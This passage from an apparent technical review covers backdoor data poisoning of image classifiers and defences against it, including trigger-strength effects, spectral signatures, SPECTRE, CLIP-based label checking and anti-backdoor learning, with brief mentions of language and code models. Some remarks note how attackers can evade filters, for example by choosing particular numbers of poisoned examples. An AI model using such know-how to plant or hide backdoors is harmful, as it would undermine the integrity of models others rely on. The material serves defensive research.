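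Wang and colleagues saw clean accuracy on MNIST drop to 82% with the faintest patch, but the noise floor probably does not explain that drop. MNIST has 784 dimensions and 60,000 training images, so κ is about 0.013, and a linear model with so little noise would lose much less accuracy.

Theories that assume unlimited data can also mislead about poisoning without triggers. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a linear model of data with frequent extreme values, in which the learner clips those values at a threshold suited to ρ. If the chance of a value larger than t falls like t⁻⁴, the calculated loss of clean performance is proportional to ρ^(3/2) when data are plentiful, but to ρ^(2/3) when dimensions and examples grow together. Cutting ρ by a factor of 100 then reduces this loss 1,000-fold in the first case but only about 22-fold in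 the second. The paper did not measure backdoors, so these exponents don't describe attack success.

### Tests on photographs

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* tests its predictions on the aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10, with 9,600 training images and 2,400 test images. The researchers poisoned aeroplanes at ρ = 0.05, using a two-by-two-pixel patch in the top left corner as the trigger. They tried 20 training strengths between 0 and 1.5 and kept the test strength at 0.5. A strength of 0.5 brightens each colour value in the patch by about 14% of its full range.

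They first trained logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, on the photographs and on artificial bell-shaped data with the same class averages and covariance. As α increased, clean accuracy rose on both datasets, while the weight on the trigger peaked and then fell. The curves for the two datasets were close. Since photographs don't follow a bell-shaped distribution, this suggests that, at least for this task, the averages and covariances contain most of what determines the outcome.

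The researchers then trained an 18-layer ResNet and averaged the results over 25 runs with different splits of the data. As before, clean accuracy rose with α, while the attack success rate peaked and then declined. Separately, they held both strengths at 0.5 and used 20 different eigenvectors of the covariance matrix as triggers, from the smallest eigenvalues to the largest. The low-variance eigenvectors gave the most successful attacks. This is better evidence about the effect of direction than Wang and colleagues' simulation, in which the low-variance direction was also the only one perpendicular to the line between the classes.

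The paper also breaks down the variance of the logistic regression's output. The direction that separates the classes accounts for 79.9%, the noise floor for 19.7%, and the trigger for less than half a percent. (The paper gives ρ for this calculation as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another.) The noise floor is large enough to matter when κ is 0.32. The trigger's tiny share is bad for defenders because it means the outputs on clean images look almost the same with a backdoor as without one.

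### Measurements with mismatched triggers

A year before this theory appeared, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a mismatch between training and test triggers on a much larger scale in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*. They varied the opacity, size or distortion of the trigger in seven attacks, including BadNets, Blended and WaNet. They trained a separate model for each training strength and tested it at every test strength, on four image datasets.

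Their results for a square patch on CIFAR-10, with ρ = 5%, show both patterns from the linear example:

| Opacity in training | Success, test opacity 0.4 | Success, test opacity 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.3 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 82.4% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 53.8% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 15.7% | 99.98% |

At an opacity of 0.2, the network hardly learned the backdoor. Above that, a faint test trigger worked well on models trained with faint triggers but failed on models trained with solid ones, while a solid test trigger worked on all of them. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern with printed stickers and tinted plastic sheets in front of a camera. Clean accuracy also matched the theory, changing by less than two percentage points and tending to be lower with weaker training triggers.

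The measurements differ from the linear theory in one respect. Lin and colleagues report that the attack success rate peaks where the training strength roughly matches the test strength, but in the linear model the peak of w depends on ρ and the clean data, not on the test strength. A likely reason is that a linear classifier responds to a trigger in proportion to its strength, whereas a network can learn something closer to a threshold and fail to respond to patches fainter than those in its training data. Lin and colleagues also found that, in the neurons involved in the backdoor, a given test trigger separated triggered images from clean ones less clearly when the training trigger had been stronger.

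Changing a trigger's strength can also change its direction v. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, a flower-shaped patch 8 pixels wide worked 99.8% of the time on a model trained with that size. Enlarging the patch to 24 pixels lowered the success rate to 29%, about the same as a failed attack on this dataset. The larger patch covers different pixels, so changing the size changes v as well as α.

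Lin and colleagues report that an attacker who chooses the two strengths separately can weaken several standard defences. One of the two responses they discuss is to modify Neural Cleanse, which looks for the target class by reconstructing triggers. Their version also considers a fainter copy of each reconstructed trigger. It found smaller triggers for every class, so the real target class stood out less. With a training opacity of 0.7, the score for how far the target class stands out fell from 80.0 to 3.9. The modified method also requires the defender to know which strength the attacker used, which Lin and colleagues consider impractical.

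The other response is to check the training data, the finished model and the incoming inputs, so that tuning the trigger to evade one check is not enough. But Lin and colleagues point out that defences at different stages can interfere with each other. If a filter removes only some of the poisoned examples, the model may learn a weaker backdoor that later checks find harder to detect. They did not test such a combination.

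### What a defender could infer

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* proposes no defence, so the following points are inferences from its results and those of Lin and colleagues.

High accuracy on clean images does not show that a model is free of backdoors. If one model scores 76% on clean images and another scores 74%, a customer has no reason to trust the first more, because a strong training trigger makes the same difference in the example. The attacks that reduce clean accuracy most have the weakest triggers, which are close to ordinary labelling errors and barely create a backdoor.

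If the attacker can only use a modest trigger at test time, moderate training triggers are more dangerous than very strong ones. Testing a defence only against solid, conspicuous patches may therefore miss the more dangerous attack. A better test would vary the strengths of the training and test-time triggers separately. Very strong training triggers are less worrying only where something limits the trigger at test time, as with a road sign. An attacker who uploads an image file faces no such limit.

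Poisoned examples add about ρα² to the variance of the training data along the trigger. By the formula for the peak, α² is about s²/ρ at the most effective strength, so the added variance is about s², whatever ρ is. In the linear model, this roughly doubles the variance along the trigger. A defender who knows how clean data vary could look for this excess, as filters based on whitening try to do.

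Low-variance directions are worth inspecting because triggers are most effective there. Regularisation also affects these directions most. With τ = 1, raising r from 0 to 0.1 reduces g_v from 100 to about 9 in a direction with variance 0.01, but only from 1 to 0.91 in a direction with variance 1. Stronger regularisation would make an attacker's best directions much less useful, but it would also suppress any legitimate signal in them, such as fine texture.

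But these directions are hard to find, because estimates of small variances from limited data are unreliable. Suppose clean data really have variance 1 in every direction and κ is 0.32, as in the CIFAR-10 test. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, the estimated variances will still range from about 0.19 to 2.45, so a defender will see low-variance directions where none exist. The problem is worse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. A defender with 500 clean photographs of 3,072 coordinates each will find at least 2,572 directions in which the sample does not vary at all, and cannot tell from the sample which of them truly have low variance. Even with 9,600 images, the researchers added a small constant to every variance to keep their eigenvector calculation stable.

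The poisoned training set can't replace clean data, because the attack increases the variance along the trigger. In the example, a direction with a true variance of 1 appears to have a variance of about 2, so a list of the lowest-variance directions in the training data could miss the trigger.

How much of this carries over to large networks is also uncertain. The exact formulas hold for squared loss, two bell-shaped classes with the same covariance, and a trigger perpendicular to the difference between them. For other losses, the paper proves that a peak exists but not that clean accuracy rises at every step. Its evidence for networks comes from one architecture and two classes of small photographs. Lin and colleagues' broader measurements support the rise and fall but show the peak in a different place. A defender can expect some intermediate training strength to be the most dangerous,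 but should measure where it lies for their own network rather than calculate it from s/√ρ.

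## Filtering training data by its directions of variation

Poisoned examples with a common trigger all shift in the same direction, so they add variance to the training data along that direction. A defender who has the data can look for the direction, remove the examples that lie far out along it, and retrain the model. This is hard because clean data also vary, often far more in some harmless direction than in the trigger's.

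### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into one of the earliest backdoor defences:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset, poisoned examples included.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the feature vector that the network computes for each.
3. Subtract the average of these vectors from every one of them, so that the cloud has its centre at zero.
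4. Find the direction in which the centred vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the centred vectors as its rows, and also the eigenvector of their covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue.
5. Score each example by the square of its coordinate along that direction.
6. Remove the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
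7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The defender doesn't need to know the target class but does need an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. Setting that limit cautiously high makes the filter discard more clean data. With a limit of 500 on CIFAR-10, it removes 750 images from every class, which is 15% of the images in a class with no poisoned examples.

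The same steps failed when Tran and colleagues applied them to raw pixels. They attribute the better results on features to training, which amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger alone predicts the label. When they added poisoned cars to the cat class, the largest singular value of the features rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

A lemma in the paper gives a distance between clean and poisoned examples at which the filter works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with the target label, and let Δ be the vector from the average clean feature vector to the average poisoned one. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The top direction separates the groups if

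|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Here, clean and poisoned examples are separated if less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie above some cut-off and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie below it.

The proof starts from the covariance matrix of the mixed class, which is the weighted average of the two groups' covariance matrices plus ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ. The last term adds ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² to the variance along Δ. Once this is several times σ², the top direction must point mostly along Δ. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, then gives the cut-off.

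Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of a dataset with ten equal classes. The target label then has about one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, so ε is about 9.1% and the lemma requires a distance of about 8.1σ. If the attacker poisons only 0.1% of the dataset, ε is about 1% and the required distance is about 25σ. A finite-sample version of the lemma replaces the 6 with a 10, which raises these distances to about 10σ and 32σ.

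These distances are sufficient but not necessary. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, and Chebyshev's inequality allows for much heavier tails than a bell-shaped cloud has. How the required separation depends on ε matters more than the constants. With a tenth as many poisoned examples, the lemma requires about three times the separation.

That gives attackers a reason to use few poisoned examples. In Seddik and Seddik's linear model, this doesn't help them, because an attacker who lowers the poisoned fraction ρ must raise the trigger strength α enough to keep ρα² constant, which leaves the extra variance along the trigger unchanged. In their model that learns features, an attacker who cuts ρ by a factor of 100 needs a trigger only about three times as strong, so the extra variance falls by a factor of 10. This calculation is for variance in the input, and a network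 that amplifies the trigger in its features may restore some of the signal.

In the paper's main experiments on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, using small marks or single pixels as triggers. The attack success rate was between 74% and 99.9% before filtering. Afterwards, it was within about one percentage point of the rate at which a network trained on clean data made the same mistake. Even in the worst case, where the filter left 57 of 250 poisoned images in place, the rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The filter also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets" to increase the clean variance.

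### Whitening and SPECTRE

In the lemma, σ² must be at least as large as the variance in the direction where the features vary most, even if the trigger points in another direction. Suppose clean data have variance 1 in their widest direction but only 0.001 along the trigger, and a filter examines the whole dataset at once. With ρ = 0.05 and α = 0.5, the poisoned examples add ρ(1 − ρ)α², or about 0.012, to the variance along the trigger, which raises it about thirteenfold to 0.013. The variance in the widest direction is still nearly eighty times as large, so the top singular vector points along that direction and the scores contain almost no information about the trigger.

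After whitening with the clean covariance, the clean data have variance 1 in every direction, while the mixed data have variance 13 along the trigger direction, which becomes the top one. The poisoned examples lie about 16 standard deviations from the clean centre, and the lemma requires only about 11. Whitening therefore suits the least-variance theorem of Wang and colleagues, because the directions it magnifies most are those in which a trigger of limited strength is most effective.

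Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, built a filter on this principle. They found that the direction separating poisoned from clean features often has low variance in real networks. But the defender in their setting has no clean sample from which to measure the clean covariance, so SPECTRE estimates it from the poisoned data:

1. Centre the features of the suspected class and keep only the k directions in which they vary most.
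2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean majority by a robust method, meaning one whose result a small share of outliers cannot shift far, wherever the attacker puts them.
3. Whiten all the examples with these estimates.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions that still have excess variance.
5. Remove one and a half times the expected number of poisoned examples, and retrain.

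The weighting in step 4 is a compromise between counting every direction equally and using only the top one. In one test with 500 poisoned images, equal weights left 3 in the data, the top direction alone left 118, and the compromise left none.

Step 1 is necessary because the number of examples needed for robust estimation grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The features had 4,096 dimensions, whose square is nearly 17 million, but each CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 clean images. With k fixed at 100, SPECTRE removed 86.8% of poisoned examples on average but only 4% in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues instead try many values of k and keep the one that gives the highest average score after whitening, which raised these figures to 98.2% and 87.1%. They also use this score to identify the target class, which worked for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

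Step 1 is also a weak point, because it discards the directions with the least variance. In the example above, SPECTRE can find the trigger only if a variance of 0.013 is among the k largest. Hayase and colleagues found that small values of k failed on weak attacks for this reason. When k was too large, the extra directions contained clean data with extreme values, which distorted the robust estimate.

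Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures and with activation clustering, another early filter. Activation clustering uses a standard algorithm to divide the feature vectors of a class into two groups, one of which should contain the poisoned examples. They specified which group to filter, then removed examples from it at random. The table gives the attack success rate after retraining on CIFAR-10, where 500 poisoned images correspond to a ρ of about 1%.

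| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |
| Periodic pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

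With 125 single-pixel examples, spectral signatures made the backdoor stronger, because the filter removed clean images and raised the poisoned share. The single-pixel attack worked down to about 64 poisoned images, but spectral signatures stopped working below about 256, so an attacker could evade the defense with any number in between. Tran and colleagues had removed most or all of 250 poisoned images in their own tests. The difference suggests that the strength of the signature depends heavily on the trigger and the pair of classes.

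SPECTRE also defended against clean-label attacks. In one attack with only 62 poisoned images, it removed all 62, while activation clustering removed 5 and spectral signatures removed none.

SPECTRE needs the robust estimate. Of 250 images with the single-pixel trigger, it removed 249 with the robust estimate, 203 with the ordinary covariance of the mixed data and 131 without whitening. With 125 poisoned images, it removed 124, 51 and 0 respectively. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that both alternatives can fail completely in a simplified setting. Whitening with the mixed covariance gives every direction a variance of 1, including the trigger's, so the top direction is no better than a random one. The poisoned examples are still somewhat unusual, which may be why this version caught some of them. In the earlier example, they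 would lie about 4 standard deviations out along the trigger instead of 16.

### When clean and poisoned examples overlap

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all rely on poisoned and clean examples of the target class occupying different parts of feature space. Training tends to produce this separation but doesn't require it, because the network has to give both groups the same label and can do so whether or not their features are separate.

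Qi and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (ICLR 2023) that an attacker can suppress the separation and still plant a working backdoor. How much this weakens SPECTRE depends on the dataset. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested SPECTRE against one of these attacks and gave it the target class and the number of poisoned examples. SPECTRE found 83% of the poisoned examples on CIFAR-10, 56% on Tiny ImageNet (a set of small photographs in 200 classes) and 17% on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes).

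These filters can also fail against ordinary attacks. Abad and colleagues ran spectral signatures with default settings on CIFAR-100. Averaged over several attacks and networks, the attack success rate after filtering was 41% at ρ = 0.5%, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. This increase is surprising at first, since more poisoned examples should leave a clearer signature.

The size of the classes may explain this. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images. If the attacker changes labels, a ρ of 1% adds 500 poisoned images to the target class, so half of the class is poisoned. At 5%, poisoned images outnumber clean ones by five to one. The lemma requires ε to be below one half, and above that the clean images are the outliers. A small ρ can therefore be far too large for a filter that examines one class at a time. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings may also have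 made the method look worse than it could be.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes spectral signatures for models of computer code, where every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even at a ρ of 1%. *GradSentry* (2026) filters data for fine-tuning language models. According to the paper, filters that compare examples with one another need plenty of data and struggle when one group is much smaller than the other, so GradSentry examines each example separately. It computes how the example would change the weights of the model's output layer, measures how evenly that change spreads over its main directions, and removes examples whose change is unusually spread out.

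### Checking labels with a second model

A defender can compare the training labels with the predictions of a model that the attacker did not influence, which avoids the question of whether poisoned and clean examples separate. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model that learned from 400 million captioned images and can classify pictures without further training.

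The method gives each training image two scores. The first is −log p, where p is the probability CLIP assigns to the image's label. A high score means the image and label don't match, as with a stop sign labelled "speed limit". The second is the same quantity, but with p taken from the suspect model early in its training. It is meant to catch clean-label attacks, because the trigger makes the model unusually confident.

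The filter flags images in the highest tenth of the first score and images in the lowest tenth of the second. It treats an image as clean only if the image is outside both the highest fifth of the first score and the lowest fifth of the second. The defender then continues training the suspect model. On the clean set, training reinforces the given labels. On the flagged set, it pushes the model away from the given labels and towards CLIP's predictions.

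The filter always flags at least a tenth of the data, so at ρ = 5%, at least half of the flagged images must be clean. Deleting all the flagged images would waste this clean data. The method can tolerate these errors because it continues to use the flagged images, with CLIP's predictions as a guide.

Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. The average success rate was 1% or less on three other datasets. Both scores contribute to this result. Clean-label attacks still succeeded 46.4% of the time with CLIP's score alone, and the average success rate over all types of attack was 25.1% with only the suspect model's score.

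This defence relies mainly on CLIP's ability to recognise the pictures, and only the second score depends on how the model learned the trigger. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CLIP classified 13.4% of images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. One of the three attacks tested on SVHN still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. With a different version of CLIP, that attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

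Xu and colleagues also prove a conditional guarantee about detection. If CLIP's score places at least 95% of all mislabelled poisoned examples of a given kind in the flagged range, then in a sample of n such examples, the chance that the filter flags less than 95% − δ of them is at most exp(−2nδ²). With 2,500 poisoned examples and δ equal to three percentage points, this bound is about 1%. A similar bound limits the share of clean examples that the filter flags.

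The guarantee covers only random variation in the sample. It assumes that the scores separate clean from poisoned examples, which is what a defender most wants to know and what an attacker would try to prevent. It also requires scores that do not depend on the examples under test, but in the experiments the suspect model was trained on the same images that it scored. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover their implementation and does not guarantee anything about the attack success rate after retraining. It therefore does not certify the defense against every attack within stated limits.

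### Measuring each example against clean references

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a filter that again uses shared directions, but first tries to remove each example's ordinary variation. It requires a trusted sample of 30 clean images per class.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute feature vectors for the training images and the trusted ones.
2. For each training image, find the weighted average of the trusted vectors from its class that comes closest to its own vector. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.
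3. Subtract that average. The remainder, called the residual, is whatever the clean references could not reproduce.
4. In each class, fit a mixture of two groups of residuals, one centred at zero and one centred at a common shift u. Continue only with classes whose shift is far larger than is typical of the other classes.
5. In those classes, remove the images whose residuals extend unusually far along u, judged by the residuals of the trusted images.

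So a pale horse and a dark horse have different baselines, but a trigger on either should leave a similar residual. The residual's direction identifies poisoned images better than its length does. When Yang and colleagues scored images by length instead, the share of poisoned images they found in CIFAR-100 fell from 99.9% to 16%.

Over twelve attacks in total, the filter found an average of more than 99.5% of the poisoned examples in each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. SPECTRE averaged 86%, 66% and 66%, even though it was given the target class and the number of poisoned examples. After retraining on the filtered data, the average attack success rate was below 1% on all three datasets. The filter removed nothing from datasets without poisoned examples.

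The filter can remove a large share of one class's clean images while removing few clean images overall. On CIFAR-100, it removed 0.43% of clean images on average. It removes images only from classes it has flagged, and each class makes up just 1% of the dataset, so if it flagged only the target class, it discarded about 43% of that class's clean images. After retraining, accuracy on the target class was 86.3%, compared with 89.9% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned images, although accuracy over all classes hardly changed.

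The trusted sample also grows with the number of classes. At 30 images per class, it contains 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for CIFAR-100, which is 6% of the training set. Finally, step 4 assumes that the attacker has one target class and that this class stands out from the rest. If an attack shifted most classes at once, a large shift would be typical and the filter might flag none of them. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several target classes to future work.

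## Finding poisoned examples by how strongly and how early the trigger is learned

Spectral filters look for examples that differ from the clean data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues object that this requires some idea of what clean data look like. They point out that robust statistics usually assumes a known type of distribution, such as a bell-shaped one, and that nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. Without one, they argue, a trigger is just another feature of the data, like ears or grass.

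### A trigger that looks like an ordinary feature

They give two demonstrations with classifiers of ImageNet photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Yet a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat could easily occur in an unpoisoned dataset.

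The second demonstration used an unmodified training set. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else could still make a classifier predict "tennis ball". Earlier work had found that antlers have the same effect for the class "deer" on CIFAR-10. By most definitions the tennis ball is a trigger, although no attacker planted it.

These examples support, but do not formally prove, the main point that a program given only the training set cannot tell whether somebody added the hats on purpose. Every defence therefore needs an assumption and can fail when that assumption is false. Spectral filters assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in feature space. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not improve clean accuracy. Clean-label attacks can violate this last assumption, because a speed-limit sign with a trigger and the right label still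 helps the model learn to recognise speed-limit signs.

The objection is weaker when the defender has outside information. For example, CLIP can detect that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is mislabelled, whatever the trigger looks like. But checking labels will not catch a poisoned example whose label is correct, such as a picture of a cat in a hat labelled "cat".

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

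Khaddaj and colleagues choose an assumption that they can connect to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be the model's average output on an example with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other examples with it. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the example's label. The feature's strength at k is the effect of one more such example:

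s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more photograph of it noticeably improves predictions for that breed, whereas one more photograph with grass changes little. For a backdoor to work, g must be low with no poisoned examples and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply at some point between the two. If 750 poisoned examples raise the margin by 15, their average strength is 0.02.

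Measuring the trigger's strength directly would require knowing which examples contain the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this as follows:

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the dataset.
2. For each training example, fit a linear formula that predicts the networks' output on it from the list of examples in each half. This formula is called a datamodel. Its weights show how much including each other example raises the output on this one.
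3. Search for the group of examples that raise one another's outputs the most.

The search relies on a lemma that relates a feature's strength to these weights. For each example with the feature, we subtract the average weight of the examples without the feature from the average weight of the examples that share it. The average of these differences is approximately the feature's strength. The subtraction is needed because every half is the same size, so adding a triggered image means removing a clean one. If a poisoned image raises the output on another poisoned image by 0.02 on average, and a clean image raises it by 0.001, the trigger's strength is about 0.019.

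A second lemma gives the guarantee. Let P be the number of poisoned examples, n the size of the training set and E a limit on the datamodels' average squared error. Suppose the trigger is stronger, by at least δ, than every other feature that occurs in P examples, when half of those examples are in the training set. An exact search then returns the poisoned examples and nothing else if

δ > 2PC√E · n^(1/4)

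for some constant C. With 50,000 images and 750 poisoned ones, the right-hand side is about 22,000 times C√E, so the datamodels must be extremely accurate. A defender also cannot measure δ without knowing the trigger. The lemma explains why the search should work, but it does not certify a particular dataset.

The exact search is also impractical because it requires P, and even a simplified version took a commercial solver several days. Khaddaj and colleagues instead start from random groups of various sizes and swap examples in and out as long as this improves the total. They repeat this 1,000 times for each size, score each example by how often it ends up in the final group, and remove the highest-scoring 10%.

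### Results and failures of the strongest-feature assumption

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with four attacks that change labels and four clean-label attacks, at ρ between 1.5% and 10%. Before filtering, the networks classified 11% to 76% of triggered images correctly. Filtering and retraining raised this to between 83% and 85%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

Spectral signatures did much worse in several of these tests, and accuracy on triggered images was only about 13% in two of them. But an earlier filter called inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help clean accuracy, beat datamodels on both clean and triggered images in six of the eight settings. Datamodels had a clear advantage only in the two settings with the simplest clean-label attack. At ρ = 10%, accuracy on triggered images was 85% with datamodels and 71% with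 the earlier filter.

The assumption failed in one setting, which had changed labels and a ρ of 5%. Khaddaj and colleagues used the true list of poisoned images to check how well the strength estimates ranked them above clean ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. AUROC was at least 97% in the other seven settings but only 60.9% in this one. Half of the dataset still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the networks to learn the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, although the attack worked very well.

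Training on random subsets of 30% of the data instead of 50% raised the AUROC to 99.3%. But the researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender wouldn't know this, and would have to try several subset sizes and train another large set of networks for each.

If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the search may return the examples with that feature. The filter could then delete photographs of a rare dog breed and leave the poisoned ones in place. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to target the planted one instead. This is reasonable if the aim is to find whatever an attacker could exploit, but less helpful to a defender who wants to remove a planted backdoor and keep the photographs of the rare breed. The method also removes a fixed share of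 the data, so it would discard examples even from a clean dataset.

Attribution methods that depend on repeated retraining also require too much compute to be practical even for moderately large models, according to *Delta-Influence* (2024). That paper uses influence functions to look for poisoned examples. These functions estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. TRAK is another approximation that requires relatively little compute. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), its errors are large enough to change the exact ranking of examples, but it reliably separates highly influential examples from those with little influence.

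That may not be enough for language models. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), one version of TRAK ranked backdoor examples slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 43% in one test and 47% in another. This version measured each example's influence on the model's explanation of its answer, so versions that measure influence on other outputs might still work.

### Isolating the examples whose loss falls first

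A strong feature should also be quick to learn, and a defender can observe this in a single training run. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tracked the training loss, which measures how badly the network fits each label, for nine attacks on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 10%. In every attack, the loss fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. In six of them, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs, or passes through the data. They explain the difference by noting that the trigger gives the network a simple rule, while a real dataset always contains some hard examples.

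Removing the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs is not enough. Some poisoned examples still have a high loss at that point, and several attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. If the defender waits longer, many clean examples also reach a low loss. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) therefore has two stages:

1. **Isolation, for the first 20 of 100 epochs.** Training proceeds normally on an example until its loss falls below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the given label. Below that threshold, training pushes the loss back up. This holds back clean examples, while poisoned ones tend to break through because the network learns them so quickly. At the end, the defender isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
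2. **Unlearning, for the remaining 80 epochs.** The network trains normally on the other 99% but trains to increase its loss on the isolated examples.

With ρ = 10%, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images, and the first stage isolates at most 500 of them. The method can still work because the model learns the same link between trigger and target class from all the poisoned images. The training objective also averages the loss separately over the isolated images and the remaining images. If all 500 isolated images are poisoned, their total weight is 1, while the 4,500 poisoned images among the other 49,500 have a total weight of about 0.09.

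ABL reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy was 84.8% with ABL, 83.6% without the defence, and 89.1% for a network trained on clean data. ABL was among the least effective against the Blended attack, which still succeeded 16% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on German traffic signs. Li and colleagues suspect this is because a faint overlay resembles patterns that also occur in clean images.

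They also kept the isolated share at 1% while raising ρ. At ρ = 50%, four attacks had success rates of 5% to 27% after the defence. At 70%, BadNets remained at 5% but Blended reached 62%. Few defenders would train on such data, so a very small ρ matters more.

Later defences use the same basic idea. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) makes the unlearning gentler by pushing the network away from a suspicious label only while the network still predicts that label. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes other successors that divide the data adaptively or use a causal model to separate triggers from true classes.

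### What makes a backdoor quick to learn

Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned examples falls faster as ρ increases. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, examined this and other factors by giving the poisoned examples a gradually increasing weight β in training:

loss on clean examples + β × loss on poisoned examples + r × size of the weights

At β = 0 the poisoned examples have no effect on the classifier, and at β = 1 they count as much as any others. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs against β. A steep initial drop means the classifier learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples have very little weight. The curve shows how readily the classifier learns the backdoor, but not in which epoch, because β does not measure training time.

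Regularisation flattens the initial slope by reducing how much the weights shift in response to the poisoned data. As β rises from zero, the best weights initially shift at a rate of −H⁻¹ times the gradient of the poisoned loss, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. A regularisation term of r times the sum of the squared weights adds 2r to every eigenvalue of H, which reduces the shift most in directions where H had small eigenvalues. In a linear classifier with squared loss and centred data, these are the low-variance directions.

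Cinà and colleagues measured the curves for linear classifiers and support vector machines on pairs of classes from three image datasets. More poisoned examples, larger or more visible triggers and weaker regularisation all made the backdoor easier to learn. Linear classifiers had to increase their weights to learn the backdoor, and strong regularisation prevented this. With some settings, clean accuracy stayed high while the backdoor mostly failed, but there were fewer such settings when the trigger was stronger.

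Networks gave a less encouraging result. The researchers fine-tuned two ResNets on ten classes of ImageNet photographs and treated more layers and longer training as forms of greater complexity:

| Network | Epochs | Attack success, ρ = 5% | Attack success, ρ = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7% | 95.1% |

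At ρ = 5%, shorter training lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points, but the backdoor still often worked. At ρ = 15%, shorter training made almost no difference. The larger network was more vulnerable in every row. Seddik and Seddik reach a related conclusion from their exact model, in which learning features lowers the trigger strength an attacker needs.

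Regularisation may also make a defence like ABL less effective, because it slows the learning of the backdoor and ABL depends on that learning being fast. If regularisation weakens the backdoor without stopping it, the poisoned examples could become harder to isolate. Cinà and colleagues did not test this combination.

Easy learning also doesn't guarantee a large effect at test time, as the earlier results on very strong training triggers show.

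### When the trigger is not learned first

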